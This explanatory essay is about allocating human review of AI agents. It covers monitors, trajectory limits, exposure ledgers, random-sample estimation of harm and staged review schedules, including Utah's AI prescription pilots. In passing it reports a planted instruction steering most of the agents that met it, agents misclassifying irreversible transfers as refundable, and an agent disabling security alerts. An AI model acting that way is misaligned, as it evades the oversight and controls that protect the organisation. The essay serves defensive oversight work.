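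GPT-4o did best of the 16 models tested, but it both stopped inside this window and named the right kind of danger in only 41% of trajectories. It stopped 31% too early and fewer than 1% too late. Many smaller models reacted to alarming words and did much worse when the researchers replaced those words with neutral ones. Current models are much stronger, so the percentages are probably out of date. The tendency to stop early still matters for a review budget, because each premature stop can use up a review before there is anything to see.

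### Setting limits on whole runs

Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *ToolChain-CRC*, propose a way to decide which finished runs to accept and which to stop or send to a person. Each step receives a risk score *S*ⱼ between 0 and 1, and the score of the run is

1 − (1 − *S*₁)(1 − *S*₂)…(1 − *S*ₙ).

This is the compounding formula again, with a different score for each step. Ten steps that each score 0.05 give a run score of 0.40, so long runs look risky even if no step looks risky on its own. Opoku and Banahene address this by using complete past runs, whose outcomes people or reliable checks have confirmed, to set the limit. They choose the highest limit that keeps the share of runs that are both accepted and bad, with a small correction for sample size, below a target.

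The steps within a run can depend on one another in any way, because the method treats the run as one unit. The guarantee requires that future runs resemble past ones. In a test with a simple agent that retrieved passages and counted things, the researchers broke that condition by making the second half of the tasks harder. The target for bad runs let through was 8% of all tasks. The actual rate was 35.5% when only final answers were checked, 22.9% with a fixed limit on whole runs, and 5.5% with the full method, which gives more weight to past runs similar to the current ones.

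It did so by intervening on 86% of the tasks. It accepted only about 14% of runs, and the bad runs it accepted made up 5.5% of the total, so roughly 40% of accepted runs were still bad. The tasks were extremely hard (retrieval failed in 91% of them), so ordinary work would need fewer interventions. But an organisation that adopts such a limit should check how many runs it sends to people, because a limit on accepted harm does not ensure that reviewers can handle the rest.

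Other methods build up evidence during the run. *E-valuator* (2025) uses repeated statistical tests to control the chance of wrongly flagging a successful trajectory at any point. *Learn then Bet* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar approach as a series of bets that the run is going wrong. Its evidence score starts at 1, rises after each step with a warning sign, such as repeated failed actions, and falls after each step without one. The monitor stops the run if the score reaches 100.

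With the experiment's settings, a step with a warning sign raises the evidence by 6.5%, and a step without one lowers it by 23%. The monitor therefore stops a run for persistent trouble but not for occasional errors. In tests on 120 programming tasks, it stopped 29 of the 98 runs that would have failed and 3 of the 22 that would have succeeded. This saved 34% of the tokens the agent would otherwise have used.

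The 14% false alarm rate is very uncertain because it comes from only 22 successful runs, and the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 35%. The theoretical guarantee assumes that new runs resemble the old ones and that the learned rules would have similar effects if one training run were missing. The method is also slow by design. At those settings, the evidence takes at least 73 steps to reach 100, so a 50-step trajectory would always end first. The method is better suited to agents that waste hours without making progress than to agents that might do serious damage in one step.

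### Fifty agents within their limits

Every action or trajectory can stay within its own limit while the total far exceeds what the principal would accept. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, simulated a company with 50 purchasing agents, each allowed to place orders of up to $50,000. The company tolerated $250,000 of exposure a day, counting only losses it could not recover. A price alert then gave all the agents a reason to buy at once.

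Every order stayed within its agent's limits, but with 50 agents, total exposure exceeded the tolerated amount in all 300 simulated runs and averaged 2.4 times that amount. It reached 9.7 times with 200 agents and 48 times with 1,000. Part of this growth comes from the set-up, because the tolerated amount stayed at $250,000 while the numbers of agents and orders increased twentyfold. Dividing the $250,000 equally among 50 agents would not work well, because each would get $5,000, too little for even one typical order of $15,000 under the researchers' pricing.

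Their solution is a shared ledger that keeps a running total. Before an order goes through, software charges the ledger 52% of the order's value, enough to cover the residual loss in 95% of cases. If the charge would take the total over the limit, the software refuses the order or sends it to someone who can authorise an exception. With the ledger, none of the 300 runs exceeded the tolerated exposure, whatever the number of agents. Average exposure was 0.48 times the limit, because the ledger charged 52% of an order's value but the company lost only about 25% on average.

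Checking the total in advance matters because a circuit breaker, which stops all agents once losses reach the limit, can let losses exceed it. Losses reached 1.03 times the limit when the breaker received loss data immediately, and 2.2 times the limit when the data was delayed by as long as the buying rush lasted.

The ledger also blocks useful work. It allowed all routine orders before the rush but only 14% of orders during it, and later orders had to wait until the account was refilled. Allowing up to 50 authorised exceptions per period restored 93% of the work after the rush and added $75,000 of exposure. With this approach, people review an order because of what the other agents have already spent, even if the order itself is unremarkable.

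The protection depends on charging the right price.

| Error | Share of runs over the tolerated exposure |
|---|---|
| Charges are half of what they should be | 32% |
| Agents pass off final transfers as refundable | 77% |
| A shared event cuts the recoverable share from 75% to 25% | 59% |
| The same event, with charges corrected a tenth of the way through the rush | 39% |

In these runs, the ledger shows a balance within the limit while real losses exceed it, so nobody has a reason to step in. Overcharging is easier to notice. At four times the correct charge, only 5% of the proposed value goes through, and people soon complain. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler therefore recommend charging too much rather than too little, and having trusted software, never the agent, classify each transaction.

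Shared events are the hardest problem because they affect many orders at once. In recorded test runs that the researchers examined, a single planted instruction led on average 84% of the agents that encountered it to take the same external action. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that agents built on one model share its weaknesses, so extreme losses don't average out as the number of agents grows. The purchasing results come from a simulation with invented prices. A real company would have to estimate its charges, and it may have no common unit for adding up data leaks and lost trust.

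### Gates before, trajectories afterwards

The running example shows when it helps to combine action review with trajectory review. Suppose the 1,000 daily actions form 20 trajectories of 50 actions. On average, each trajectory has one privileged action, nine that reach outside the workspace and 40 edits. An action takes three minutes to review and a trajectory takes 30, so the daily budget of 100 action reviews could instead cover ten trajectories. Reviewers recognise all harm, as in the first version of the example. When they read a trajectory afterwards, they can undo none of the loss from privileged actions, half of the loss from actions outside the workspace and 80% of the loss from edits.

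| Arrangement | Actions reviewed at gates | Trajectories read afterwards | Expected loss prevented or undone | Share of the 96 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gates only | 100 | 0 | 36 | 38% |
| Random trajectories only | 0 | 10 | 25 | 26% |
| Gates on privileged actions, then random trajectories | 20 | 8 | 40 | 42% |
| Gates, plus trajectories that a monitor flags | 71 | About 3 | 55 | 58% |

Privileged actions should be reviewed at gates, before they run, because a later review can't help. Three minutes of the remaining review time prevent more expected loss when spent reading a trajectory (0.25 units) than when spent on one more action outside the workspace (0.2 units), because the trajectory reader also covers the 40 edits that nobody would otherwise check.

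That advantage is small. Gates alone do better if a trajectory takes longer than about 38 minutes to read, or if nobody can undo the loss from actions outside the workspace. In the second case, the mixed arrangement saves only 33 units. If good notes from a model cut the reading time to ten minutes, reviewers could read all 20 trajectories and still check every privileged action, saving about 71 units.

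The last row of the table assumes that attackers cause the harm, so each day's ten harmful actions fall within two trajectories. The monitor flags 10% of harmless trajectories and 56% of harmful ones, the latter being the lowest average in Huang and colleagues' tests. People then read about three trajectories and have time to check 51 more actions at gates. Even a mediocre monitor helps a lot here because the harm is concentrated in a few trajectories.

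The mixed arrangement also helps when harmless-looking steps add up to serious harm. Suppose each trajectory has a 2% chance of causing an additional loss of 100 units in this way, and people can undo half of that loss if they find it. Gates that show only single actions would miss all of it, and the share of loss they prevent would fall from 38% to 26%. Combining gates on privileged actions with review of eight random trajectories would prevent 35%.

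Having few gates also limits how often false alarms interrupt harmless work. If a monitor with a 5% false alarm rate can stop the agent at any of 50 actions, it will interrupt 92% of harmless trajectories. If it can stop only the one privileged action, it will interrupt 5%. Reviewers may also be more attentive when they review larger units, as Anthropic's users seem to be with plans. However, reading a long record afterwards is a different task from approving a plan.

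## Learning how often harm occurs from uneven review

When actions are ranked by review value, reviewers check the ones where they prevent the most harm, so their records cover only those actions. In the running example, reviewers check privileged actions and actions outside the workspace every day but never check edits. At a 1% base rate, the agents make about eight harmful edits a day, or 240 in 30 days, and none appear in the review records.

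### Why the risk score always seems right

If reviewers see only the actions that score above a monitor's cutoff, every harmful action they find will have a high score, and the monitor will appear to detect 100% of harm. The review records will also contain no examples of harmful low-scoring actions, so if the organisation retrains the monitor on them, it may score such actions even lower.

Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, where an earlier decision determines which outcomes are known. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) illustrates it with bail. If a judge jails a defendant until trial, nobody can find out whether the defendant would have appeared in court if released. Medicine has a closer parallel to review, which *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces to work from 1983. When doctors give the definitive test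 only to patients who already look ill, they can misjudge how accurate their first impressions were.

*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) points out that standard corrections for biased samples often fail here. Such corrections usually give extra weight to observed cases that resemble the unobserved ones. If nobody reviews edits, there are no observed edits to weight.

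*Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) proves that no calculation based only on review records can rule out that every unreviewed edit is harmful. Two organisations could have identical records even if all the unreviewed edits were harmless in one and harmful in the other. Any method that uses only those records must give both organisations the same answer, so an upper limit that is safe for the second has to allow for 800 harmful edits a day.

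Real organisations also learn of harm in other ways, such as when a customer complains or a program stops working. These signs show that at least some harm occurred, but an edit that corrupts a few figures may never cause a complaint or a visible failure.

### Counting each finding by its review probability

The remedy is to review a few actions of every kind at random and correct for how few they are:

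1. Divide the actions into classes and give each class a review probability above zero.
2. Have software draw the actions at random within each class, and record the probability that applied to each one.
3. When a reviewer finds a harmful action, count it as 1 divided by its review probability.
4. Add up these counts to estimate the total number of harmful actions.

If reviewers check 10 of the 800 edits each day, each edit has a 1 in 80 chance of review, so each harmful edit they find counts as 80. Statisticians call the total of these counts the Horvitz–Thompson estimate. It is right on average because a harmful edit enters the sample one time in 80 and then counts 80 times. To estimate losses instead of the number of harmful edits, the organisation multiplies each count by the loss the action would cause.

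Suppose the organisation takes the ten reviews from actions outside the workspace, and edits turn out to be harmful 3% of the time instead of 1%. After 30 days, its records might look like this:

| Kind of action | Actions | Reviewed | Harmful actions found | Each one stands for | Estimated harmful actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privileged and irreversible | 600 | 600 | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| Reaching outside the workspace | 5,400 | 2,100 | 21 | 2.57 | 54 |
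| Reversible edits | 24,000 | 300 | 9 | 80 | 720 |
| All | 30,000 | 3,000 | 36 | | 780 |

The unweighted estimate of the base rate is 1.2%, from 36 harmful actions in 3,000 reviews. Weighting the reviews raises the estimate to 2.6%, with edits making up an estimated 92% of harmful actions.

Using some reviews to learn how often harm occurs only slightly reduces the harm prevented. At the original 1% base rate, moving ten reviews to edits lowers it from 36 units a day to 34.5. The 34.5 excludes any harm that random reviews may prevent by deterring a strategic model.

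The main drawback is that the estimates are noisy. If eight of the 800 edits are harmful each day, ten random reviews find none of them on about 90% of days, and the estimate for those days is zero. On most of the other days it is 80. Over 30 days the estimate has a standard error of about 4.6 harmful edits a day, more than half the true figure, and after a year the standard error is still 1.3. Large weights also magnify reviewers' mistakes, since one harmless edit wrongly reported as harmful adds 80 to the total. A second person should therefore check every edit that a random review reports as harmful.

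The weights are only right if the organisation knows the review probabilities. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives two conditions for an exact estimate. Selection must depend only on recorded features, and every kind of case must have some chance of selection. A random draw by software meets both conditions. A reviewer who opens an edit because it looks odd may well prevent harm, but nobody knows how likely that edit was to be reviewed, so the organisation should leave that edit out of the estimate unless the random draw also picked it.

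### Collecting tax and measuring evasion

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has long used separate audits to estimate how much tax people underpay and to collect that money. It audits about 15,000 random tax returns a year for the estimate and chooses other returns by risk for collection. Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, tested whether one set of audits could do both. They tested each method on records of random audits from 2006 to 2014, using it to select 600 returns a year from more than 10,000.

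| How the method chose returns | Tax recovered | Average error of the estimate | Spread of the estimate (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predicted underpayment | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% |
| At random, with higher probabilities for riskier returns | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% |
| At random, without regard to risk | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% |

The risk-weighted draw recovered 95% as much tax as pure ranking, and its estimates of the average underpayment were almost exactly right when averaged over repeated trials. But individual estimates varied so much that a typical one was further from the truth than the biased estimate from pure ranking. An organisation that needs only one estimate might reasonably prefer pure ranking. As results accumulate, though, the errors of the risk-weighted draw tend to cancel out, while the bias from pure ranking can persist.

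Pure ranking also benefited in this test from two years of random audits, which every method began with, and from a statistical model that estimated results for the returns it had skipped. An organisation that has never reviewed an edit has no such audits to start from. Using a tenth of the audits for random checks cut the bias from 16.4% to 6.1% but also reduced recovered tax by $2.3 million.

### What a month of clean reviews rules out

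If reviewers check 300 random edits and find no harm, the weighted estimate is zero, but the true rate may be higher. The rule of three gives an upper limit on that rate of about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence, after *n* random reviews that find no harm. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who were reporting operations without complications.

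The derivation is short. If a share *p* of edits is harmful, the chance that *n* random edits are all harmless is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The limit is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

If reviewers check ten edits a day for 30 days and find no harm, the limit is 1%, so the organisation can't rule out up to eight harmful edits a day. The running example uses this rate, and edits account for 40 of its 96 units of expected loss. Edits could therefore still be the largest source of harm after a month in which reviewers found none. If reviewers find just one harmful edit among the 300, the limit rises to about 13 a day.

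Even a better sampling plan would still require many reviews. Ruling out 240 or more harmful edits among the month's 24,000 takes about 298 reviews of randomly chosen edits, all finding no harm. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari show that any equally reliable plan, even one that adapts as results come in, would need at least about 95 reviews on average when none of the edits are harmful.

The rarer a harm is, the more reviews it takes to rule it out. Kaur (2026) says in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that ruling out a 1% rate in safety tests requires 299 clean trials. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) gives 2,995 for a rate of 0.1%, which would take about 300 days at ten reviews a day. At the same pace, ruling out a rate of one in 100,000 would take 82 years. Kaur concludes that evidence other than test results must establish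 safety against the rarest harms. Random review has the same limit, since it can show whether edits cause frequent small losses but not whether one edit in a million will be a catastrophe.

### What the rule of three assumes

The rule assumes that reviewers miss nothing. If they catch only some of the harmful actions they see, the limit has to be divided by their catch rate:

limit ≈ 3 / (*n* × catch rate).

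If reviewers catch 80% of harmful edits, 300 clean reviews are consistent with up to ten harmful edits a day instead of eight. At the 13.6% catch rate that Anthropic measured for its testers, the limit rises to about 58. The same correction applies to the weights, so a harmful edit found at an 80% catch rate counts as 100 edits instead of 80. The catch rate is also uncertain. In the earlier example, where reviewers stopped 40 of 50 test cases, a cautious organisation would use the lower end of the likely range, 67%, and allow for 12 harmful edits a day.

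*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) makes a weaker assumption, that auditors would notice any new kind of misbehaviour that appeared at least ten times in their sample. This is more realistic for subtle problems but makes the limit much looser. With 300 reviews, a problem would have to affect about 5% of edits to have a 95% chance of appearing at least ten times.

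The reviews must also be independent, like the harmless cases used to set a monitor's cutoff, so reading the 300 or so edits in eight trajectories would give much weaker evidence than reviewing 300 edits drawn one by one. The limit applies only to the month in which the reviews took place, because a new model or set of tools could change the rate the next day.

Another condition is that the organisation fixes the number of reviews in advance. Some systems instead let an agent act alone after a certain number of clean approvals in a row, and restart the count after each failure. An agent whose actions fail 5% of the time has a 5% chance of passing 59 reviews without a failure. But if it can keep trying, it will eventually pass 59 in a row. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026), a paper by a company that sells such a system, calculates that this takes 392 approvals on average. Stopping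 when the results look good therefore requires a statistical method designed for repeated looks at the data.

The paper also warns about applying the rule to many classes at once. An organisation that judges 100 separate classes of action, each at 95% confidence, should expect to clear about five wrongly.

Finally, the limit is not an estimate of the rate. After ten clean reviews of a new kind of action, its harm rate could still be as high as 26%. An organisation that put 26% into the ranking formula might move the action to the top of the queue merely because it had few reviews. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) cautions that using such limits to be conservative can backfire in later decisions. If every possible rate had seemed equally likely before the ten reviews, the chance of harm on the next action would be 8.3%. Most organisations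 know enough about an action to start from a more informative assumption.

### Where measuring and preventing conflict

An organisation that only wanted to measure harm would distribute its reviews differently from one that only wanted to prevent it. The statistician Jerzy Neyman worked out the best distribution for measurement in 1934. If class *h* contains *N*ₕ actions, and *S*ₕ is the spread (standard deviation) of the quantity being measured, then

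share of reviews for class *h* = *N*ₕ*S*ₕ / (sum of *N*ₖ*S*ₖ over all classes).

Neyman's rule assigns more reviews to large classes, because they contribute more to the total, and to varied classes, because a few reviews are a poorer guide to the rest. When the aim is to count harmful actions, the spread within a class is √(*p*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the chance that an action is harmful. If *p* is 1% in every class, the spread is the same too, and the rule gives the same result as reviewing an equal fraction of each class. When the aim is to measure losses, the spread also grows with the size of the loss, so dangerous classes get a larger share of the reviews.

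The table compares these distributions in the running example, with 100 reviews a day. The last two columns give the standard errors after 30 days. The true figures are 10 harmful actions and 96 units of expected loss a day.

| Aim | Privileged | Outside the workspace | Edits | Harm prevented a day | Error in harmful actions a day | Error in loss a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent harm | 20 | 80 | 0 | 36 | No estimate | No estimate |
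| Prevent harm, with a small sample of edits | 20 | 70 | 10 | 34.5 | 4.6 | 24 |
| Measure losses | 20 | 38 | 42 | 29.7 | 2.2 | 14 |
| Count harmful actions | 2 | 18 | 80 | 9.6 | 1.7 | 29 |

Reviewing every privileged action helps both to prevent harm and to measure losses, so the two goals conflict only over the other 80 reviews. Reviewing edits is a poor way to prevent harm, but edits are so numerous that leaving them out makes the measurement useless. The first ten reviews of edits reduce prevention by 1.5 units a day and make an estimate possible. Another 32 reduce prevention by a further 4.8 units and lower the error in the loss estimate by about 40%. For most organisations, the first ten are clearly worthwhile, but the next 32 probably aren't unless they face a decision that depends on the estimate, such as whether to give agents wider permissions.

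Using Neyman's rule requires knowing the spread of each class before doing the reviews that would reveal it. If an organisation estimates the spread from past results and has found no harmful edits, it will calculate a spread of zero for edits and stop reviewing them, which brings back the original bias. A fixed minimum amount of review for every class prevents this.

Splitting a class can make a small sample more useful. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari suggest sampling more heavily from subgroups that are more likely to contain missed cases. Suppose, as before, that 50 of the 800 edits follow a stranger's e-mail and have a 10% chance of being harmful. Ten reviews a day spread over all edits would find about two harmful ones from this group in a month. If five of the ten went to the group, they would find about 15. Each harmful edit found there would represent 10, and each one found among the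 other 750 would represent 150. The upper limit on harm among those other edits would be less tight, since a month of clean reviews would still be consistent with about 15 harmful ones a day instead of eight.

### Reassigning test runs as failures appear

So far the organisation has set its review probabilities in advance. It could also shift its review effort as results come in. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury (2026) tried this for pre-deployment tests of agents in *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*. They used 70 airline customer-service scenarios and 824 recorded trials in which an agent built on GPT-4o dealt with a simulated customer. Each scenario had an impact score from 1 (looking something up) to 5 (an irreversible action).

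The method keeps a range of plausible failure rates for each scenario, based on its results so far and those of similar scenarios. Before each trial, it draws one rate at random from each range, multiplies it by the scenario's impact score and runs the scenario with the highest result. Scenarios with few trials have wide ranges, so they sometimes draw a high rate and are run again.

The researchers compared this with equal allocation by replaying the recorded trials 30 times. The table gives the failures found, weighted by impact, as a share of those that would have been found with perfect foresight in the same number of trials.

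| Trials | Equal allocation | Adaptive method |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 25% | 86% |
| 100 | 26% | 80% |
| 300 | 37% | 90% |
| 700 | 81% | 99.7% |

With 50 trials, the adaptive method found 3.5 times as much impact-weighted failure as equal allocation. With 700, the ratio fell to 1.2 because by then both methods had used most of the recorded trials. Much of the early gain came from avoiding scenarios that never failed, which took up 34% of the trials under equal allocation and 3% under the adaptive method. A simpler rule that usually picked the scenario with the highest product of impact and observed failure rate also did well, reaching 82% with 50 trials.

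These results come from testing, where a tester can run the same scenario again and a failure harms nobody. In live review, each action happens only once and a reviewer has to recognise the harm. The tests also had a high failure rate. About 43% of the first 50 trials failed under equal allocation, which quickly provided data for adjusting the allocation. If 1% of live actions were harmful, 50 random reviews would include an average of 0.5 harmful actions, so reassigning reviews in this way would take much longer to help.

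The adaptive method also produces the same bias as ranked review. About 87% of its first 50 trials failed, twice the share under equal allocation, so its results would badly mislead anyone who used them to measure the agent's reliability. It would also be a mistake to assume that the scenarios that the method stopped testing are safe. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury warn that a scenario with few trials and no failures should be considered unexamined rather than verified as safe.

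## Reviewing more heavily early in a deployment

So far, the organisation in the running example has carried out 100 reviews every day. It could instead do more on some days and fewer on others, for example by checking a new agent closely at first and less closely later.

One reason to review more heavily early in a deployment is that many faults are present from the first day. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes an agent that turned off security alerts because it thought a user's instruction not to send Slack messages also covered monitoring notifications. An agent that misreads an instruction like this will probably do so again, so finding the first case early prevents later ones.

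Early reviews are also more useful because the organisation knows least at the start and can use what it learns for longer. If 1% of actions are harmful, reviewers checking 500 random actions a day would find about 50 harmful ones in ten days, compared with about ten if they checked 100 a day. The organisation can use those cases to correct its risk scores for the rest of the deployment. If reviewers find no harm in 5,000 actions, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 0.06% on the harm rate, at 95% confidence. Reaching that bound takes ten days at 500 reviews a day and 50 days at 100.

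### How much harm a fault causes before someone catches it

A persistent fault keeps causing harmful actions until someone fixes it. Suppose reviewers check a share *p* of all actions at random and always recognise harm, and someone fixes the fault as soon as they catch one harmful action. Let *N* be the average number of harmful actions up to and including the one they catch. The first harmful action always happens. With probability 1 − *p* nobody reviews it, and the organisation is back where it started, with another *N* to come on average. So

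*N* = 1 + (1 − *p*)*N*, which gives *N* = 1/*p*.

If reviewers check 10% of actions, a fault causes ten harmful actions on average by the time they catch it. If they check half, it causes two. When review happens before an action takes effect, the action they catch does no damage, so the averages fall to nine and one. At 10% review, about one fault in 20 causes more than 28 harmful actions.

Faults last longer on average when reviewers miss some harm, because *p* must be multiplied by their catch rate. At a catch rate of 80%, the average number of harmful actions by the time a fault is detected rises from 10 to 12.5. Slow repairs add to that total. A fault that causes five harmful actions a day and takes two days to fix adds ten more, however many actions people review.

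### Spreading 10,000 reviews over 100 days

Suppose the organisation has 10,000 reviews for the first 100 days, during which its agents take 100,000 actions. It could do 100 reviews a day throughout, or 500 a day for ten days and about 56 a day afterwards. The table also includes a milder schedule. Its figures are based on the assumptions that each fault causes several harmful actions a day and that reviews continue at the later pace until someone catches the fault.

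| Reviews a day, days 1–10 | Reviews a day afterwards | Harmful actions from a fault present on day 1 | Harmful actions from a fault that begins on day 50 | Share of faults present on day 1 for which this schedule is best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 10 | 10 | 10% |
| 250 | 83 | 4 | 12 | 50% |
| 500 | 56 | 2 | 18 | 90% |

The choice depends on when faults begin. If a share *q* of them is present on day 1 and the rest begin after day 10, the average number of harmful actions per fault is *q*/*p*₁ + (1 − *q*)/*p*₂, where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares reviewed in the two periods. With a fixed total of reviews, this is lowest when

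*p*₁/*p*₂ = 3√(*q*/(1 − *q*)).

The 3 is the square root of 9, because the second period is nine times as long as the first.

Reviewing 500 actions a day at first is better than an even pace only if more than half of all faults are present from the start. The milder schedule is better if more than a quarter are, and at worst it lets a late fault cause 20% more harm than an even pace would. An organisation that doesn't know when its faults begin should therefore choose something like the milder schedule. Checking every action for the first ten days, the most extreme choice, would use all 10,000 reviews and leave none to catch a fault that began on day 11.

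Heavy early review also does little about faults that rarely cause harmful actions. If a fault causes only one harmful action in the first ten days, reviewers who check half of all actions have a 50% chance of missing it. If they miss it, the fault causes another 18 harmful actions on average. The overall average is therefore 1 + 0.5 × 18 = 10, the same as with an even pace of review.

The organisation also needs enough reviewers for the busy period. If two reviewers who tire as in the earlier example did 250 reviews each, they would catch about 26% of the harmful actions they saw, and a fault present on day 1 would cause nearly eight harmful actions on average. With ten reviewers doing 50 each, the average would be 2.6. The organisation may find it easier to borrow eight colleagues for ten days than to employ eight more reviewers permanently.

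### Rules for loosening and tightening

A review schedule that relaxes on day 11 regardless of what reviewers have found wastes much of what they learned. Factories have long used inspection rules that depend on results. Under ISO 2859-1, an international standard for inspecting goods in batches, inspectors check a sample from each batch and reject the batch if the sample contains too many defects. Inspection starts at a normal level and changes under the standard's switching rules.

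| Change | When it happens |
|---|---|
| Normal to tightened | Inspectors reject two batches out of five or fewer in a row |
| Tightened to normal | Inspectors accept five batches in a row |
| Normal to reduced | At least 10 or 15 batches in a row give good results (the number depends on the sampling plan), production is steady and the responsible authority agrees |
| Reduced to normal | Inspectors reject one batch, or production becomes irregular |
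| Tightened to no inspection at all | Inspectors have rejected five batches at the tightened level, and the supplier has to improve before inspection resumes |

Tightened inspection usually keeps the sample size but allows fewer defects, while reduced inspection often uses a sample about 40% as large. Under the rules, it takes longer to qualify for lighter inspection than to lose it.

For AI agents, a batch could be one day's actions of one kind. Suppose a sound agent has a 5% chance of failing each daily check, and an agent with a serious fault has a 50% chance. The sound agent has a 46% chance of passing 15 days in a row, while the faulty one has about a 1 in 33,000 chance. But the rules respond only to what reviewers find, and reviewers find less when they check less. Under the 500-a-day schedule, a fault that begins on day 50 still causes about 18 harmful actions before the first discovery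 can trigger tighter review.

An organisation can also reconsider after every review, using the sequential probability ratio test that the statistician Abraham Wald developed for military production during the Second World War. It first chooses a harm rate it would accept, say 0.1%, and one it would not, say 1%. The test then keeps a running ratio of how well each rate explains the results:

1. The ratio starts at 1.
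2. A harmful action multiplies it by 10, because such an action is ten times as likely at the 1% rate.
3. A harmless action multiplies it by 0.99/0.999, or about 0.991.
4. If the ratio falls to 1/19, the organisation reviews less. If it reaches 19, the organisation reviews more.

These limits keep the chance of each kind of mistake to about 5%. The organisation can relax review after 326 harmless reviews in a row. One harmful action adds about 254 reviews to this, and two among the first 185 lead to tighter review. Ruling out a 1% rate of harm with the rule of three would take 299 harmless reviews. This method takes only 27 more, and it lets the organisation check the results at any time and still relax review after a single harmful action. At 20 privileged actions a day, though, 326 reviews would take more than 16 days, even if none of them found harm.

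Both methods assume that the agent stays the same. OpenAI warns that the evidence used to justify confidence in one generation of models may not be enough for the next. The organisation should therefore return to its early level of review with each new model version. With the same 10,000 reviews, it could check 250 actions a day for ten days after each of two model releases and about 62 a day otherwise. A fault that arrived with either model would cause about four harmful actions, and any other fault about 16.

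A new tool or permission needs only a partial reset. If agents use a new e-mail tool for 50 actions a day, reviewing half of those takes 25 reviews a day. Full resets after every small change would use up the review budget, and people would soon stop reporting small changes.

### Utah's AI prescriptions

Utah has built staged physician review into a trial of an AI system that prescribes acne treatments. Since 5 October 2026, an app from the start-up Nolla Health has assessed adults with mild to moderate acne from photographs and a questionnaire, and chosen a cream or gel from a short list. According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026), a physician checks every prescription before it is issued for the first 100 patients. The app then prescribes by itself for another 400, and a physician reviews its choices afterwards.

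Accounts of the last stage differ. HealthDay describes a monthly check of at least 10% of prescriptions, while KDXU's *Utah First to Launch Acne A.I. Prescriptions* describes a weekly sample. Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah* adds that Nolla must report adverse events to the state within 24 hours and disclose how often physicians agree with the AI.

In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, calls the first hundred patients critically important, in addition to the more than 10,000 cases the company tested beforehand. A hundred patients are enough to reveal common errors but not rare ones.

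| True error rate | Chance of at least one error in 100 prescriptions | Chance of at least one error in 500 prescriptions |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 98% | Almost 100% |
| 1% | 63% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 39% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 5% |

If physicians found no errors in the first 100 prescriptions, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%. After 500 without an error, the upper limit would be 0.6%. But physicians will probably disagree with some prescriptions. NDTV Profit's *AI Is Now Writing Prescriptions For Acne In This US State* reports that the AI agreed with doctors in more than 96% of cases in Nolla's internal tests. Four disagreements among the first 100 patients would be consistent with a true disagreement rate of 1% to 10%, and some would be differences of opinion that competent doctors also have with each other.

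These numbers seem reasonable for creams whose side effects are mostly redness, dryness or peeling. They would be far too small for a drug that could kill one patient in 1,000 if the AI chose badly. In the last stage, with a 10% check, a new persistent error would reach ten patients on average before a physician saw a case. More patients could receive the wrong cream before the next monthly review.

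Utah set stricter conditions for Legion, a company whose AI handles prescription renewals and must pass patients to a clinician if it detects signs of suicidality or mania. The Utah Department of Commerce requires physicians to review the first 250 decisions beforehand and the next 1,000 afterwards. Legion moves to monthly random samples only if physicians agree with more than 98% of the first group and more than 99% of the second. This is close to a switching rule, because progress depends on results as well as on the number of patients.

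The second requirement is much more likely than the first to stop an AI that physicians disagree with too often. If physicians would disagree with 2% of the AI's decisions in the long run, it has a 44% chance of passing the first stage but less than a 1% chance of passing the second. If they would disagree with 0.5%, it has about a 96% chance of passing both. Physicians still review every decision in the second stage, which makes the weakness of the first less important, but a patient may already have the medicine by the time a physician reviews the decision.

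Doctronic, another company in Utah, renews prescriptions for existing treatments. According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, physicians must review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, and about 10% at random after that. Counting each class separately prevents a good record with blood-pressure pills from reducing review of antidepressants, but it also takes longer. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the programme was still in its first phase after the company published five months of results.

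### Trust and habit among developers

Most users of coding agents loosen review without any formal rule. In Anthropic's February 2026 study, experienced users approved every action automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupted the agent more often. Anthropic describes this as trust building gradually, with users no longer approving each step and instead intervening when something needs correcting.

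Some of the evidence supports that view. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled, while human interventions fell from an average of 5.4 per session to 3.3. People who review an agent less because its work has improved are acting sensibly.

But Claude Code's default settings at the time required users to approve every action, so some users may have taken a while to turn off prompts they never wanted. Anthropic acknowledges this, and adds that experienced users may interrupt more because they take on harder tasks. The common reasons for interrupting also had little to do with danger. Users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases, and the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. Some of those corrections may have prevented harm, but the interruptions mainly show that people were following the work.

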